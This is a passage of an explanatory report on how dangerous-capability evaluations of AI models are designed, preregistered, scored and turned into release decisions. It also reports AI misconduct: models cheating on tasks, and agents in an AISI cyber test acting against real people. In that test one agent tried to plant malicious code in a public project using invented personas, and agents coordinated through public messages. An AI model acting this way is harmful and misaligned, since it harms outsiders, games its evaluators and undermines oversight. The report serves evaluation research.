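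For the kinds of judgement METR tested, these results support the Codex-Max report's assumption that success on software tasks overstates what a model can do in less orderly work. But like other negative results, they depend on elicitation. A new employee at METR would learn which evaluations it already has and why it rejected earlier ideas. If the models did not get that information, some of their designs may have failed for lack of background knowledge rather than judgement. METR could test this by giving the models the same briefing as a new employee and asking staff to rate the designs without knowing who wrote them.

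## How evaluators guard against favoured conclusions

METR could have defended publishing a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of either 11 hours or more than 270 hours. When several choices are defensible, people tend to be most easily convinced by the one that suits them, even when they are honest. Careful evaluators therefore adopt rules that limit their own choices.

### Who gains from which answer

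A developer usually gains from a low score, because a high one may require it to delay a release or pay for safeguards. *We need a Science of Evals*, by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, notes that deciding not to deploy a model could have significant financial consequences for the company.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much wording can matter when an estimate is close to an important number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"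 would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside evaluators have a different problem, because they depend on developers for access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who fears that the company will not invite him back unless his report is favourable. He argues that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, can't deal with this pressure and don't cover recent employment or pending job offers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues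 that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

These are reasons to be watchful, but they don't show that anyone changed a result. Evaluators also don't always lose access after criticizing a company publicly. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected, among other things, to the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic still let METR's staff work inside the company that August. However, outsiders can't see the criticisms that an evaluator decided not to make.

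Some researchers may benefit from finding danger because their funders and readers care about catastrophe, but there is less evidence for this incentive. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds work on existential risks. This funding might give them an interest in finding danger, but it doesn't show that anybody inflated a score. He also finds that these organisations have close ties to the AI industry, which could give them the opposite incentive. METR has also published reassuring conclusions, including its report on Codex-Max. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, so its finding there was more alarming than it had predicted.

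Readers often can't weigh such interests. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most omit the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. If reports disclosed these, readers would know which way the results might be biased. Other safeguards restrict what evaluators can change after seeing a result, so they work whatever the evaluators' interests are.

### Fixing the plan first

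An evaluator preregisters a test by writing down the tasks, budgets, scoring and analysis before she collects any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this best practice. It wants evaluators to review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they set up the model. A draft with blanks for the numbers is useful because the evaluator must decide what each possible score would mean before she knows which one she will get.

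Preregistration makes it hard to pass off a later decision as an earlier one. If our evaluator registers a budget of two million tokens and the model fails, she can still raise the budget to 50 million, but readers will know that she did so after the failure. If she registers "obtains the flag" as her definition of breaking in, she can't quietly add active defenders to the definition once the model succeeds. Preregistration takes preparation time, which is scarce when a developer offers access for only two weeks, and it risks committing her to a bad plan.

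Reuel, Schellaert and colleagues have proposed PREP-Eval, a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. Under *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a study that omits preregistration and disclosure fails one of the standards even if its causal reasoning is sound.

Starace's comparison of scaffolds on GAIA was a preregistered capability evaluation, though it tested general skills, not dangerous ones. Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, but for Anthropic's models this held only on the easier questions. Without a registered prediction, an author could have reported the easier questions as the main result and treated the rest as secondary. A plan can still miss questions that its author doesn't think of beforehand. In this study, the size of the largest difference depended on how one counts attempts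 that ended in a connection fault.

A registered plan must also predate the data to rule out hindsight. *Frontier Lag*, which audited academic papers rather than testing models, had a registered protocol and listed where the final analysis departed from it, so readers can judge each departure. But the timestamp shows only that the protocol was registered before the manuscript went online.

### AISI's checklist

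AISI spent two months standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments, and produced a checklist for researchers. The steps include establishing an appropriate baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis and conducting a pilot study.

To find out whether a new scaffold helps, our evaluator compares its score with a baseline from the same model on the same servers in the old scaffold. Without this baseline, she might credit the scaffold with a score that the model would have reached anyway. She chooses her analysis beforehand so that she can't try several and keep the one with the most favourable result. She also runs a pilot on a few servers to check whether the scorer works and how much the results vary, so that she can fix bugs before the real test. She should leave the pilot servers out of the final score because she has already adjusted her methods to them.

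The checklist also covers data leakage, in which information from the test reaches the people or systems being tuned for it. The International Network describes tuning on the reported tasks as one of the most common and consequential elicitation mistakes. It cites AISI's protocol, which splits tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for initial exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score.

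Suppose our evaluator has 25 servers for the final score and writes 20 equally good prompts, and the model succeeds half the time with each. If she tries every prompt once on each of the 25 servers, the best of the 20 will score nearly 70% by luck alone, but on new servers it would fall back to about 50%. If she chooses the prompt on other servers and then runs only that one on the final 25, luck in choosing the prompt can't raise the final score.

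Setting tasks aside for exploration and tuning leaves fewer for the final test. With 25 single attempts and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more, so an evaluator with a thousand tasks could reserve a much larger share for the final score.

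AISI's researchers report the techniques that didn't help as well as those that did. AISI says it does this to avoid duplicated effort and improve its methods. The practice also guards against selective reporting. If ten teams try a technique and only the one that gained 8 points writes it up, everyone else will overestimate the technique. However, AISI describes its reporting as internal knowledge sharing, which protects its own judgement but doesn't by itself let outsiders see what failed.

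In its checklist, AISI also tells researchers to try every prompting technique that might improve performance, but no checklist can establish when they have done so. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms and has a working group on them.

### When to stop repeating a test

METR found that a model's success on a task can vary a lot between runs even with the same agent and prompt, so its 2024 example protocol includes a rule for repeated runs. If a developer's safety argument depends on being 95% confident that the model is below some threshold, the evaluator runs every task once and calculates a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator can either keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for early stopping, or treat the model as above the threshold.

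The rule is unsound without the correction, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and the evaluator has built 100 new servers. In each round she runs the model once on every server, then pools the results from all rounds so far. The intervals below use the usual approximation, which treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Rounds so far | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval | 99% interval |
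|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 of 100 | 45% | 35.2% to 54.8% | 32.2% to 57.8% |
| 2 | 89 of 200 | 44.5% | 37.6% to 51.4% | 35.4% to 53.6% |
| 3 | 132 of 300 | 44% | 38.4% to 49.6% | 36.6% to 51.4% |

Without a correction for repeated testing, the evaluator would stop after the third round and report that the model was below the threshold. But she had given herself three chances to get that result, and would have continued if the third round had not produced it.

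To see how much this matters, suppose the model's true success rate is exactly 50%, so that the test should not clear it. With a single round, bad luck pushes the whole 95% interval below the threshold about 2.5% of the time. (The other 2.5% of errors put it above.) The chance of wrongly clearing the model grows with every extra look:

| Maximum number of rounds | Pooling all results | Keeping only the latest round |
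|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 7% | 12% |
| 10 | 10% | 22% |

The last column describes an evaluator who discards each disappointing round and starts again. Pooling the results is better, but an evaluator who pools them and is willing to keep testing indefinitely is still certain to clear the model eventually.

METR doesn't specify a correction. The simplest is to fix the maximum number of rounds beforehand and divide the permitted error among them. With at most five rounds, the evaluator would use a 99% interval each time instead of a 95% one. This keeps the total chance of wrongly clearing the model to about 2.5% or less. In the example, the 99% interval after three rounds still includes 50%, so she has to continue or treat the model as above the threshold. The correction costs money because a 99% interval needs about 73% more attempts to be as narrow as a 95% one.

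Wrongly clearing a model by chance does limited damage because, as METR points out, such a model is probably only just above the threshold. In the example, a model with a true rate of 60% would almost never pass. METR expects more of the uncertainty to come from whether the threshold is in the right place, though it says potentially catastrophic capabilities may call for much more than 95% confidence.

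METR's second option gives developers less reason to run small, noisy tests. A developer would benefit from such a test if an inconclusive result counted as a pass. Under METR's rule, a noisy test produces a wide interval, which probably includes the threshold, and the developer then has to pay for more runs or accept the precautions.

METR scores a model's average success rate over runs rather than whether it ever succeeds, partly because a score that depends on a single lucky run makes it easier to get a desired result by repeating the test. METR also thought the average suited its tasks, because a model would have to do most of them reliably to accumulate resources. It would have used a different measure for a task such as building a biological weapon, where one success in many attempts is enough.

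### Reporting every variant and treating models alike

Even an evaluator who runs each test only once can choose among several ways of analysing the results. She can guard against picking the one that favours her conclusion by reporting the result under every variant she tried. METR did so in its November 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic, where the main measure was an index of combined benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other choices of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

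Someone could have published only the 1.1 to play down the acceleration, or only the 2.9 to raise alarm. A confidence interval wouldn't capture this difference, because it shows how much the data might have varied under one analysis and doesn't include the effect of choosing another. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

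The International Network asks evaluators to record which elicitation settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. Keeping these records takes time, and publishing them in full can be unwise when they include a scaffold that makes a model better at attacking computer networks. Readers shown twelve variants of an analysis may also not know which to believe, so evaluators should name their main analysis in advance and present the others as checks on it.

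Applying a change to every model prevents another kind of selective adjustment. If a developer drops five unfair tasks from its own model's test but not from a rival's, its model will look better or safer than the rival's by more than it should. METR avoided this by dropping the same seven tasks from both Codex-Max's and GPT-5's results. The drawback is that evaluators have to rerun older models, which their developers may have withdrawn.

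The Network advises always scoring every model the same way, but says prompts and other settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Our evaluator could still treat the models equally by spending three days tuning a scaffold for each, with the same development servers and the same number of trial runs. If she spends three weeks on the new model and one afternoon on the old one, some of the difference in their scores will come from the extra tuning.

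### Blind scoring

When evaluators score blind, the person who judges a run doesn't know which model produced it or whom each verdict would help. This matters most where scoring requires judgement. A program can check whether a model submitted the correct flag, but a person has to decide whether a failure was real or spurious, and whether a model that reached the answer by an odd route was cheating.

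An evaluator could take 40 failed runs, half from this year's model and half from last year's, remove the names and dates, and give them to two colleagues in random order. The colleagues classify every failure before anyone reveals which model it came from. Even if they know that only the new model is awaiting release, they can't be more lenient towards it, because they can't tell which runs are from that model. Both colleagues read all 40 runs, so the evaluator also learns how often they disagree, which shows how much the score depends on who classifies the failures.

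Blinding may fail, since a model can have a recognisable style or state its own name. Removing every clue takes work and may remove information that the reader needs. An engineer who knows the scaffold's history will often diagnose a failure faster than someone reading an anonymous transcript. A reasonable compromise is to have the engineer describe what happened and a blinded reader decide how to count it. Blinding also does not correct for badly chosen tasks, such as unrealistic ones.

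### Tests rewritten after a bad result

Developers can also respond to a high score by replacing the test, which METR's protocol often recommends as a first step. However, METR warns that this can weaken a developer's public commitment to act at a certain score. After reaching that score, the developer will be under intense pressure to decide that the test was wrong, and will have many opportunities to write new tests that give a different answer. Suppose a model breaks into 60% of the servers in a test where the threshold is 50%. The developer objects that real companies have active defenders, adds them to the test, and reports a new score of 20%. The new test may well be more realistic, but the developer corrected only a feature that made the test too easy and not those that made it too hard, such as a low token budget.

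METR proposes that independent experts and, where possible, the public scrutinise the new tests and their results. The developer can also have outsiders approve the new tasks before the model attempts them, run older models on the same tasks, and keep publishing the old score next to the new one. It can also treat the model as above the threshold until the new result is in, which removes the advantage of working slowly.

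### Outside access and redacted evidence

A second team that independently repeats a test can expose choices the first team did not know it was making. Canada's industry department (ISED), in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to publish enough for others to replicate their evaluation or its methods where feasible. Replication is often not feasible for dangerous-capability evaluations, because only the developer has the model before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited model access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

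Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called on all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The letter, signed by more than 100 people, also demanded that the evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings. One argument for embedding evaluators is that testing only the finished model misses earlier problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short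 of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had promised.

METR's work at Anthropic illustrates the remaining difficulty, which Brookings summed up in the title *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Readers of the public report can see METR's conclusions, but not most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

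The agreement provided some protection by allowing METR to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another analyst might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation against the evidence.

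Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. METR said of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. That report was about the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. The later assessment was about how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which is the kind of information competitors want most.

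White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, explained the redactions in a letter of 4 December 2026 to the chair of a House of Commons committee. She wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide would also give it, and outsiders can't tell from the redacted text whether it is the real one.

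A second evaluator could check METR's conclusion without anyone publishing the confidential evidence. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to give several organisations access and to let them report where their conclusions differ. If another team received the same evidence and analysed it before seeing METR's answer, the public would learn whether two groups had independently reached the same conclusion. The developer would have to spend more staff time and trust more people with confidential information. The second team should also have different funders and social ties from the first, or both may be biased in the same direction.

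### When the plan does not fit the model

The main objection to fixed plans is that new models behave in ways nobody foresaw. METR's 2024 protocol, for example, set the token budget at a minimum of twice the cost of the human labour a task would need. METR saw little reason to go much higher because agents generally didn't make good use of much more computation. That was a fair description of agents at the time, but AISI later found in experiments that newer models do make use of far larger budgets, so an evaluator who kept to the old reasoning would now underestimate them. Similarly, a plan written before GPT-5.6 Sol might have had no rule for a model that cheated on several of the most informative tasks.

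Evaluators can plan for some surprises by registering conditional rules in advance. For example, an evaluator could register that if more than a tenth of the runs hit the token limit, she will double the limit and repeat every run, including those of an older model used for comparison. She then chooses her response before she knows which conclusion it will favour.

An evaluator can explore surprises that no rule covers freely and label the work as exploratory. Suppose her planned test gives zero successes in five attempts with two million tokens. She sees in the logs that two runs ended in the middle of a promising attack, so she tries five more with 50 million tokens, and two of them capture the flag. She reports the planned result first, then the extra runs and her reason for making them. Readers can see that the 50-million-token budget was not part of the plan and that she made only five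 extra attempts.

How much the "exploratory" label weakens a conclusion should depend on the conclusion. If the flags are genuine, the model can break into the server, even though she found this out by exploring. The rate of two in five is less reliable, because she chose the budget after seeing which runs had been cut off. Unplanned changes that lower a score need the most caution. If she had discarded two successes because the server seemed too easy, the exploratory result would not justify clearing the model. She should instead write the new difficulty standard into a second plan and run the model on servers that neither she nor the model has seen.

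## How much elicitation is enough for a decision

A registered plan fixes how much effort an evaluator will make, but it can't show that the effort is enough. If the model fails after three weeks' work on the scaffold, a critic can say that six weeks would have been enough, and after six weeks, that twelve would have. More testing never settles this argument, because the disputed claim is that nobody, with any resources, will ever get the model to break into such a server.

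Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what particular people could do with it, given their skills and money, before the next opportunity to change the decision. Evaluators therefore usually defend this smaller claim rather than one about everything the model could ever do.

### Matching the effort to an attacker

Suppose our evaluator is worried about criminal groups of two or three people who can each spend $20,000 on the model in the six months before she tests it again. She now claims that no such group will get the model to break into a small company's server in that time. She can support this claim by showing that a team with more skill, money and time tried and failed.

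Redwood Research treats such a team as a stand-in for the attackers, so it judges the elicitation by comparing the team's labour and skills with the attackers'. In its example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the terrorists combined, and each is probably more skilled.

An evaluator's elicitation effort has to be compared with that of all the attackers together, because only one of them needs to succeed. Suppose 20 criminal groups each have a 5% chance of finding a scaffold that works. If they search independently, the chance that at least one group finds one is about 64%, while an evaluator only as good as a single group would have a 5% chance.

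Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart mention access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. A criminal who uses the model through the developer's website has neither, unless somebody steals the weights.

Attackers can also use scaffolds that other people publish. The evaluator's team can use them too, so it keeps its lead on the day of the test, but not against methods that appear later. Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still restrict it. Once the weights are public, the evaluator's elicitation would have to match that of the whole machine learning community, which Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't do.

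A critic can still object that the criminals have more money than the evaluator assumed, and records of past attacks can help assess that objection. No evidence could show what unlimited effort would achieve.

### From a test score to a risk

A team that outperforms the attackers on the test servers still hasn't shown what the attackers could do to real companies. Redwood Research divides the argument from test results to risk into four steps. The developer specifies a measure of risk, constructs a stand-in task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and uses that performance to estimate the risk. For our evaluator, the measure could be the number of small companies that the criminal groups break into each month with the model's help.

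That measure may leave out the harm that matters most. For example, it would not detect a model that helped criminals defraud companies without entering their servers. Evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of, and Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss.

The stand-in task can be too narrow. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard set, evaluators can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attacks aren't drawn from it. For example, the invented servers have no employees, so evaluators can't learn from the test whether the model would get in by tricking one.

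Training on human demonstrations can fail to elicit a model's abilities however much effort goes into the demonstrations, because it teaches the model to work as people do, which may not suit it. A person can spend a week on a demonstration that the model would produce in five minutes and may still show it the wrong method. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to imitate those experts might lose a habit that helped it.

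A low score can imply a large risk when there are many attacks. Suppose the model succeeds in 2% of attempts on the test servers, and the 20 groups each attack 50 companies a month. At the same success rate, those 1,000 attacks would produce 20 break-ins. If real defences cut the success rate to a tenth, there would be two. If the groups learned from their failures, there could be more than 20. The test measured only the success rate on the test servers, so the evaluator needs separate evidence about real defences and how criminals work.

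### Barnett and Thiergart's objections

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed test sets no upper bound on a model's capabilities, partly because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. They add that a model can learn during a task, so it might fail tests of the separate parts of an attack but then learn the missing skill from a manual halfway through a long attempt.

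Matching elicitation effort to an attacker's is hardest when the attacker is a state. A state may have more money and expertise than any evaluator, and the upper limit of its abilities is secret, so evaluators can't tell what they would have to match. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models. A thief could then fine-tune the model, an ability that is otherwise one of evaluators' main advantages.

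Later improvements in elicitation create a similar problem. Developers often rely on a model failing tests of easier precursor skills, which they expect to appear well before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order. A better elicitation method could bring out both kinds of skill at once, so the precursor tests would give no advance warning.

Barnett and Thiergart's paper contains much of the best reply. To assess misuse risk, evaluators only need to find the capabilities that people could elicit, and they can probably elicit more than amateurs can. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that a state with skilled hackers might not bother using a model that doesn't significantly exceed human ability, unless it made attacks much cheaper or allowed them on a new scale.

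That last point was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. A state has more reason to invest in models like these than in those of 2024.

The reply therefore works for only some decisions. If a model stays on secure servers, a thorough team can support a claim about what small criminal groups could elicit and renew it with regular tests. Against states, the developer needs other protections, such as security strong enough to prevent theft, because it can't show that its evaluators would find what a state would. The reply also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no person had managed to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart thought it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of 2024 overlooked important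 threats or under-elicited models, so a developer has to show that its own tests are better.

### A worked safety margin

A test uses the elicitation methods available when it is run, but the decision it informs covers the following months. METR's 2024 protocol therefore has the developer leave a safety margin by adjusting the score for later elicitation before comparing it with a threshold.

Suppose the evaluator measures a new model's time horizon on cyber tasks at 5 hours, with a 95% interval from 3 to 9 hours. The attack that worries her takes a skilled person about 20 hours, so she sets the threshold there. She multiplies the horizon by 1.5 to allow for improvements that another team could find now. She also assumes that better scaffolds will double the horizon of the unchanged model every eight months. After *t* months, the adjusted horizon is

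measured horizon × 1.5 × 2^(t/8)

| Starting figure | Measured | Adjusted, now | Adjusted, after six months | Reaches 20 hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 5 h | 7.5 h | 12.6 h | 11 months |
| Top of the interval | 9 h | 13.5 h | 22.7 h | 4.5 months |

On the central estimate, the model stays below the threshold until the next test in six months. But if the true horizon is at the top of the interval, the model crosses the threshold after four and a half months. A cautious evaluator would test again after four months or ask for more safeguards now. If the developer planned to publish the weights, neither estimate would be reassuring, because nobody could withdraw the model when it crossed the threshold.

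The threshold needs a justification too. A model with a horizon of 12.6 hours would complete some attacks that take 20 hours, so an evaluator who sets the threshold at 20 hours accepts some risk. METR says that choosing a threshold requires deciding what probability of catastrophe is acceptable and estimating how likely a model with a given score is to cause one. In 2024, the only threshold it was willing to defend was a score of one hour on its protocol. It thought a model below that score was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a fourfold increase in the scale of training.

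### Choosing the allowance to suit the conclusion

The size of the allowance can decide the outcome by itself. With a measured horizon of 5 hours and a threshold of 20 hours, a total allowance below a factor of 4 clears the model, and one above 4 does not. A developer who knows the score can look for reasons to use 3, and a critic can look for reasons to use 5.

There are precedents for both small and large gains from better scaffolding. METR's work on GPT-4's scaffold in 2024 multiplied the model's success rate by about 1.3, while Project Naptime multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's by about 14. Neither project measured time horizons, and they started from scaffolds of very different quality, so one could argue that either is the better guide.

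Evaluators can limit this freedom by fixing the allowance before the test, as they would fix the scoring. They can base it on how much the scores of similar models rose in the months after their evaluations, and apply it to every model. They can also publish the ratio of the threshold to the measured score, which is 4 here. A reader who expects later elicitation to multiply the horizon by 6 can then see that this would put the model over the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* similarly proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations.

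A very large allowance makes the test useless, so it isn't a safe default. With a 20-hour threshold and a 20-fold allowance, any model with a horizon above one hour would fail, whatever the evaluator learned about it.

Developers have had trouble with margins in practice. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or keeping the best of several answers. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Its policy at the time included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't use its methods to predict such a buffer with confidence and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

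### What the policies require

Under-elicitation can help or hurt a developer, depending on the policy. If the developer has to act only when a test demonstrates a capability, weak elicitation helps it avoid acting. If it has to act unless it can rule the capability out, weak elicitation leaves it with a poor argument that the capability is absent, and it has to pay for more safeguards.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July describes the attackers it considers. One threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns well-resourced teams that want to develop new ones, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. For models that could automate much of AI research, the attackers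 include users backed by leading states.

The policy doesn't specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks it is too early. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and has to approve the reviewers.

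The strong argument is an industry-wide recommendation that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The original policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also had a safety margin, which let a model keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic says it can still pause under the new policy.

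In February 2026, just before the change, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Rather than rely on those judgements alone, it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists the possibility that they do among the report's limitations.

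According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of the framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so failing a test doesn't rule out a capability. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A model that reaches the High level in biology or cyberattacks requires security controls, and it also needs safeguards against misuse before its release. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for the next level, Critical, and the framework called for halting further development until it had.

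OpenAI soon faced that situation with Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from several days of internal tests and from expert assessments, and it told the public without waiting for proof that Astra had these capabilities.

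The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that the company gets a warning before a model reaches that level. The company aims to test models with the kind of scaffolding that people are likely to build. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and plans a response. The company's own governance bodies judge whether the case for releasing a model is adequate.

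The European Union's code of practice comes closest to making attackers' abilities the legal standard for elicitation. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could achieve, and to include a safety margin for under-elicitation and later improvements. The developer makes the first judgement, but must report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can enforce the underlying law. If the developer can't show that a risk is acceptable with the margin included, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law.

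The code's standard still depends on an estimate of what attackers can do. A developer who assumes attackers are unskilled can meet the standard with little work, unless the AI Office challenges that assumption.

### When safety limits the test

An evaluator who wants to match an attacker has to give the model what an attacker would, including internet access. AISI did this in its cyber tests and also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In July 2026, some of the models used their internet access against real people.

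AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

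AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October 2026, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor runs as they happened, and changed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its evaluations. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Other evaluators may make similar changes, since American agencies issued voluntary guidance in October that urges AI developers to harden their test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

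These limits weaken a negative result. A real attacker's model can download a new tool, look up a recently published flaw or deceive an employee by email. A tested model that can't do these things may fail where the attacker's would succeed. The evaluators then lack some of the advantages that the argument from matching requires. A success is more impressive under these limits, because the model had fewer resources.

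Evaluators can offset some of the effects of restricting network access by putting copies of common tools and databases of known flaws inside the closed network, and by adding simulated employees for the model to deceive. They can also check the logs of failed runs for blocked requests. If a run ended soon after the controls blocked a tool that any attacker could download, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability. If the model requested nothing outside the network in any failed run, the restriction is less likely to be the cause, although a model that knew it had no internet access might not have tried.

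AISI could also measure the restriction's effect on scores by rerunning some of the models it tested before the change on the same tasks under the new controls. If success fell from 40% to 30%, evaluators could include that difference in the allowance for later models. Without such a comparison, a drop in scores between the summer and autumn of 2026 could be due to the new controls as much as to the models.

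Open network access also made the results less reliable as a measurement. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The usual calculations for repeated runs assume independent attempts, and these were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. Closing the network prevents the first problem, and AISI's new checks that every task has a working solution should prevent the second.

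Live monitoring raises the same scoring problem as cheating, because nobody knows whether a stopped agent would have solved the task by permitted means. Counting stopped runs as failures would make the most aggressive models look the least capable, so the evaluator should report the score both ways, as METR did for Codex-Max.
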